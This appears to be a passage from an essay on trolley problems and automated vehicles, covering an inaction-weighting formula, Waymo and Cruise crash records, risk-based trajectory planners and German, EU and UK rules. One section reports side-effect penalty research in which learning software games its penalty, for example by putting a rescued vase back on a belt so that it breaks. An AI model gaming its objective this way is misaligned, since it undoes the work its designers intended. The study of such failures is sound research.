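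Suppose a vehicle can stay on course, with 1.0 expected deaths, or swerve towards somebody else, with 0.3. If harm by acting counts twice as much as harm by not acting (k = 2), the weighted harm of swerving is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is less than 1.0, so the vehicle swerves. If k = 4, the weighted harm of swerving is 1.2 and the vehicle stays on course. The choice changes at k = 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3.

Unlike the formal doctrine of double effect, this rule can handle uncertainty, and an outsider can see exactly how much it favours not acting. With any finite k, the rule will always favour acting if doing so saves enough lives. Someone who believes a machine must never kill would need an infinite k, but then the vehicle could not swerve if doing so carried even a one-in-a-million risk to somebody else.

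The experiments do not determine k. In Ritov and Baron's first vaccine study, a student who would accept at most 8 deaths from a vaccine to prevent 10 from the disease was using a k of roughly 1.25, and one who would accept only 1 was using roughly 10. More than half of the students fell in this range, and no finite k describes those who would accept no deaths from the vaccine. In the later study without an upper limit, the average answer implies a k of about 258, perhaps because a few answers were enormous. The permissibility ratings that Cushman and colleagues collected cannot be converted into a ratio of deaths.

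Even if everyone gave the same number, a programmer could have a moral reason to reject it. If the vehicle is like Foot's driver, k should be 1. If Hübner and White are right, the extra weight should apply only when acting would harm people who are not involved in the crash.

### What counts as doing nothing

To apply k, the software has to distinguish harm that the vehicle causes by acting from harm that would have happened anyway. It therefore needs a default course, which is the behaviour that its designers treat as doing nothing. This could be keeping the steering wheel still, following the planned path at the planned speed, or braking in its lane.

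Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, faced the same problem with software that learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They wanted it to do its task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. Their method subtracts from the reward a penalty that depends on how far the world has moved from a baseline. They compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

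The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the software started. With this baseline, some penalties led the software to prevent changes it hadn't caused. In one simulation, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. In a trolley case, the five people are alive at the start, so their deaths would count as a change just as much as the death of the one, and there would be no asymmetry between acting and not acting.

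Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the software had done nothing from the beginning. The deaths of the five are then part of the baseline and add no penalty, while the death of the one does. But this baseline can lead software to undo its own work. In another simulation, the software earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. With some versions of the penalty, it then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if it had done nothing. A rescue robot with this kind of penalty could likewise reduce the penalty by undoing its rescues.

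The third baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment only. It worked well in the simulations, once the researchers allowed for delayed effects. But they point out that it fails for a car on a winding road. If "doing nothing" means giving no command, the car will crash at the next bend, so the baseline at every moment is a crash. The system then gets no penalty for damage the crash would also have caused, such as spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they note that a baseline that suits every task is hard to define.

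The same problem affects people's protection. Let rᵢ be the risk of death that a manoeuvre imposes on person i, and bᵢ the risk that person would face on the default course. One way to apply k only to added harm is to calculate the cost of each manoeuvre as

Σ [rᵢ + (k − 1) × max(rᵢ − bᵢ, 0)].

In the earlier example, the person in the path of the swerve faces no risk on the default course, so the penalty for swerving is still 0.3 + (k − 1) × 0.3 = 0.3k.

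Suppose the road bends and a pedestrian steps out ahead. If the vehicle follows the bend at its planned speed, it will certainly kill her. If it keeps its wheel still, it will leave the road and expose a man on the verge to a risk of 0.3. If it brakes in its lane, the pedestrian faces a risk of 0.3 and a motorcyclist close behind faces a risk of 0.2. The table gives the cost of each manoeuvre with k = 4.

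| Default course | Follow the path | Keep the wheel still | Brake in lane | Selected manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the path | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Follow the path |
| Keep the wheel still | 4.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | Keep the wheel still |
| Brake in lane | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Brake in lane |

The risks and the value of k are the same in every row, but the vehicle always takes the default course. In the first row, it drives into the pedestrian at full speed, because braking would add a risk to the motorcyclist. In the second, the man on the verge gets no special protection, because he is standing where the vehicle would go if nobody steered it. With k = 1, the vehicle would leave the road in every row, whatever the default. The larger k is, the more the outcome depends on the definition of the default, which a programmer may have chosen for convenience.

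Braking in lane seems the most defensible of the three, since other road users expect a driver to brake in an emergency and can leave room for it. This argument rests on what people can fairly expect of each other on the road, so it would justify braking even if nobody described braking as doing nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues mention another possible baseline, defined by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, in which inaction means that nobody ever switched the system on. On that baseline, the car is still in the garage and poses no risk to the pedestrian, the man on the verge or the motorcyclist. Every risk on the bend is then an added risk, so k multiplies all of them equally and no longer affects the choice. The costs are 4.0, 1.2 and 2.0, in the same order as the expected deaths, so the vehicle selects the manoeuvre that kills the fewest people on average. Foot would have reached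 the same conclusion by treating the vehicle as a driver. The company that sent the car out would find it hard to object, since the car endangered none of these people until the journey began.

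## Automated vehicles on the road and the rules that govern them

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and their operators have to report crashes. These reports are the obvious place to look for real trolley cases. We can learn a lot from them about how often the vehicles hurt people, but very little about whether the vehicles' software ever selects who is hurt.

### What crash records can show

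By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect average human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas. Totals marked "about" are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

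| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Any injury, two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Any injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Any injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |

The company calculated these figures itself. Its data on human drivers come from police records, which miss many minor crashes, so it adjusts them for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. Quartz (2026) also notes that the vehicles drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. But chance cannot explain a gap as large as 3 against 58, and a modest error in the adjustment would not remove the gap in injuries.

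To recognise a trolley case in crash data, an investigator would need to know who else the vehicle could have hit, which manoeuvres the software evaluated, what risk it predicted for each person, and why it selected one manoeuvre over the others. Waymo's crash counts include only the outcome of the manoeuvre the vehicle made, so they leave out anyone it would have hit had it made a different one.

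The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle. This makes sense because police data leave out untouched vehicles too. Suppose, though, that a driverless car swerves around a child, and a motorcyclist falls while trying to avoid the car. This is about as close as traffic comes to the switch case, but the comparison would not count the crash if the motorcyclist never touched the car.

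Crashes for which details are available mostly look nothing like trolley cases. Understanding AI reviewed the 45 most serious crashes in a batch of Waymo's data that ran to June 2025. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off.

Furey and Hill (2020) argue in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that very few accidents are trolley-like, and that vehicles that always chose wrongly in those would still save many lives by avoiding ordinary human errors. Waymo's figures support the second claim. The company estimates that its vehicles had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and no plausible number of wrong choices in trolley-like cases would outweigh that reduction.

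Furey and Hill give no figures for the first claim, which is hard to establish. Suppose investigators examined every Waymo crash over 271 million miles and found no forced choice between victims. The true rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles, because after zero events the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the distance. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so at one forced choice per 90 million miles, a country with only automated vehicles would have about 33,000 a year. The real number may be close to zero, but 271 million miles is too short a distance to show that.

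### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The best-documented crash of a driverless taxi involved a harmful act but no choice between victims. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. Cruise (2024) later published two investigations it had paid for, one by a law firm and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined their timelines.

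| Seconds before (−) or after the car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | After the cars' light turns green, a pedestrian steps into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The Cruise car is doing 5.5 mph and accelerating. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's. The Cruise car has reached 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her without braking. |
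| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again with her underneath. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet. |

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car's first collision with the pedestrian may have been unavoidable, even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented any contact, since the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. The car's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get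 in the car's way. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both investigations present Cruise as favourably as possible.

The second movement is easier to judge. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay in place after a severe collision, and to pull over to the edge of the road after a milder one. The software used its latest tracking data to work out where the car had been hit, but the laser sensors were detecting only the woman's raised leg. It therefore classified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no room to pull over, but because of a map error the software did not register this.

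Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that these responses are meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a collision. Engineers call the intended end state of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the word "minimal", the term means only a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash, not the least risky option available.

The car had already stopped. If it had done nothing more, it would not have dragged the woman, and Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made her injuries much worse. Dragging her did not save anybody else. In a trolley case, the harmful act benefits somebody, but here the only possible benefit was a clearer traffic lane.

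Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the ordinary sense, and concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. The harmful act was one the engineers had programmed as the car's safe fallback. They had good reasons for the general policy, since a car that blocks a lane after every scrape can cause another crash. Koopman suspects they were also responding to complaints about stranded robotaxis. The policy failed here because the car was operating on incorrect information about where the woman was.

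This suggests a reason for inaction that doesn't depend on the distinction between killing and letting die. By staying still for a minute, the car could have given people time to find out more. Remote staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact and saw that it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. The bystander at Thomson's switch already knows everything and would gain nothing by waiting, so experiments with the standard cases can't show how much this reason should count.

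Cruise could hardly have found the fault by driving more test miles. It estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven just over five million. It recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that the car would have stayed still with the new version.

The case also shows that a crash report can omit a crucial act by the vehicle. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, left out the dragging, and so did a second report ten days after the crash. Anyone who read only those reports would have concluded that the car had braked for a woman thrown in front of it by another driver. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* records that the company accepted a $500,000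 criminal fine.

### Do trolley cases mislead engineers?

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids warned in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that crashes differ from trolley cases in three ways. Many people plan a vehicle's responses in advance, whereas one person decides at the switch. Trolley cases leave out questions of moral and legal responsibility, which we cannot ignore on a real road. The person at the switch also knows what each option will do, while a vehicle can only estimate the outcomes.

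All three differences appear in the Cruise case. Teams of engineers had settled the car's response long before the crash. Responsibility was spread among Cruise, the pedestrian who crossed against the signal, and the Nissan driver, who fled and whom the police considered most at fault. The car also failed to detect the most important fact, that the pedestrian was underneath it.

In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich argued that trolley cases rest on assumptions that are in tension, because the vehicle must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to select its victim. He recommended that ethicists instead study ordinary driving, such as approaching a crosswalk or turning across traffic, because vehicles do these things constantly and any policy on them has effects on a huge scale.

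A company that decides how much its cars should slow for people who will probably get out of the way is trading safety against speed thousands of times a day. In the seconds before the Cruise crash, for example, the car sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, so this looked like a success. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left less time to react when something unexpected happened.

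The transport researcher Noah Goodall also argued in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that vehicles distribute risk all the time, even when nobody crashes. The Cruise car moved slightly to the right within its lane about 4.6 seconds before it hit the woman, possibly to give her more room. If a cyclist had been in the bicycle lane on that side, the car would have reduced the woman's risk by adding a little to the cyclist's, and no crash report would have mentioned it.

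Keeling, who intended his skidding motorcyclist as a bystander case for vehicles, accepts most of these differences but denies that they make trolley cases irrelevant. He argues that if a vehicle has to weigh a small risk to one person against a larger risk to another, its designers need to know what makes one outcome worse than another, and simple cases with fixed outcomes help them work this out. Others point out that vehicles learn to drive from data and never consult a moral principle. Keeling similarly replies that someone still has to judge whether what the vehicles have learned is acceptable.

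Critics of trolley cases tend to show how useful the cases are by relying on them. Furey and Hill, for example, use one to show that vehicles should not simply save the most lives. They imagine a vehicle that must hit either a passenger who is wearing a seat belt or one who isn't. Steering towards the belted passenger would probably save a life, but it would also penalise people for being careful.

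But Keeling's defence is limited, because verdicts on cases with known outcomes do not settle how to distribute risk. Suppose a vehicle can impose a 50% risk of death on one person or a 10% risk on each of five. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 either way. Some people would spread the risk so that nobody bears too much of it, and others would have no preference. Both groups could agree on every trolley case with known outcomes, so designers also need cases about risk.

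### Planning with risks

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, at the Technical University of Munich, built software that works with risks from the start. In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), they describe a planner that works roughly as follows:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next few seconds.
2. For each path, it estimates the probability that the vehicle will collide with each person nearby, and how badly the collision would injure them, given factors such as speed and mass.
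3. It multiplies the two to get each person's risk.
4. It combines these risks into a cost and selects a path with a low one.

The fourth step involves most of the ethical choices. The researchers use five principles: minimise the total risk, give priority to whoever would be worst off, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the danger, and never impose more than a maximum acceptable risk. They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic situations. The planner treats staying in lane like any other path unless a programmer adds a weight for harm caused by acting.

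The principles can conflict. In an invented example, a car is about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches from the opposite direction. The overtaking car can pass close to the cyclist or swing out wide. The table gives the expected number of deaths if vehicles made each manoeuvre 100 million times.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclists | Passengers | Oncoming drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
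| Pass close | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Pass wide | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

A planner that minimises total risk passes close, and one that gives priority to the worst-off person passes wide. Suppose the car scores each manoeuvre by adding the total risk to w times the highest individual risk, then picks the manoeuvre with the lower score. Passing close scores 10 + 8w and passing wide scores 11 + 4w, so the car passes wide whenever w is above 0.25. Better sensors would improve the risk estimates in the table, but they would not determine what w should be.

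This is a choice about who dies, although nobody can identify those people when the programmer makes it. Passing wide would save five cyclists and kill three passengers and three oncoming drivers. No single overtaking manoeuvre resembles the switch case, since each carries a risk of about one in ten million, but the company that sets w for its whole fleet faces a very similar choice.

Often there is a third option, which is to wait behind the cyclist until the road is clear. That may be safer for everybody, but the programmer then has to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, because a planner designed only to minimize risk would never drive the car at all.

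A risk-based planner also does not solve the problem that injured the woman in San Francisco. If the vehicle has not detected someone underneath it, the planner will assign her a risk close to zero and rate moving off as low-risk. Engineers can reduce this danger by making the software assign more uncertainty to its estimates after a collision, especially when it has just lost track of a person nearby.

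### What the rules say

Governments have begun to limit how vehicles may distribute harm. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 guidelines for automated driving. For unavoidable accidents, Guideline 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender or physical condition, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the same guideline, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

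The second and third of these provisions seem to contradict each other, since a program that reduces the number of victims has to count them. The commission explained that such a program might be defensible if it reduced the risk to every road user by the same degree, before anyone could know who the victims would be. It admitted that its members had not fully agreed about this.

The condition is hard to meet. Switching the whole fleet from passing cyclists wide to passing them close would save one life in every 100 million manoeuvres, but it would more than double the danger to cyclists, so it would not reduce everyone's risk equally. Gogoll and Müller's argument for minimising harm has a similar weakness, because someone who cycles everywhere and never owns a car is not equally likely to be in every position in a crash.

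The last provision resembles Hübner and White's protection for uninvolved people. It is just as hard to apply, because the guideline leaves unclear whether a pedestrian on a crossing takes part in creating the risks.

The guidelines are advisory, but Germany's law on autonomous driving, which came into force on 28 July 2021, made part of them binding by adding new sections to the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal features. Parliament left out both the ban on offsetting victims and the protection for uninvolved people, so the Act does not say whether a vehicle may swerve into one person to save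 five.

Even the ban on using personal features, the clearest of these rules, creates a problem for risk-based planning. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die in the same collision. If a planner takes this into account, it will steer away from the older person because of a personal feature. If it doesn't, it will rely on estimates of harm that are known to be wrong. The safest reading of the German rule is that the planner must use the same estimate for both. Treating them equally in this way would slightly increase the number of expected deaths.

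In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), the European Commission's expert group doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a vehicle does in an unavoidable crash. It proposed instead that such behaviour can be ethical if it emerges from how the vehicle distributes risk all the time, with the aim of making roads safer and protecting different kinds of road user more equally. Vehicles might therefore have to take special care around cyclists and pedestrians, who are more vulnerable than people in cars. In the overtaking example, this favours passing wide. Geisslinger and colleagues drew on these recommendations for their five principles.

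The expert report has no legal force either, but in 2022 the EU adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. It also forbids weighting human lives by personal characteristics, and vehicles must not prioritize protecting the people inside over protecting the people outside. A manufacturer therefore could not lawfully sell a car that always puts its occupants first, even if many customers wanted one.

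The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, contains no rule about choosing between victims. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Much of the Act depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with small pilot schemes before that.

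| Rule | Numbers of victims | Personal features | Uninvolved people | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German guideline 9 (2017) | No offsetting, but a general program to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Prohibited | Must not be sacrificed | Advice |
| German law (2021) | Reduce harm, with no rule on trading lives | Prohibited | No specific rule | Binding |
| EU expert report (2020) | No formula for crashes | Extra care for vulnerable kinds of road user | No specific rule | Advice |
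| EU regulation (2022) | No rule on trading lives | Prohibited | People outside the vehicle must not rank below those inside | Binding for vehicle approval |
| UK Act (2024) | No rule | No rule | No rule | Law, but not yet fully implemented when passed |

The British standard of a careful and competent driver gives a designer little help with a trolley case, because such drivers disagree about those cases, and a driver with half a second to react does not follow a policy. The standard is much more useful for the Cruise crash, in which the car dragged a woman along an open lane. Rules about choosing between victims would not have applied, but Exponent found that an attentive driver would have stayed put, which is the kind of evidence the standard calls for. German law could lead to the same result. It defines a minimal risk state as a standstill in the safest possible place, with the greatest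 possible safety for passengers and other road users, and it requires a human supervisor who can switch the vehicle off remotely. However, the Cruise car waited only a twentieth of a second before it moved, and a supervisor would need the car to wait for an instruction.
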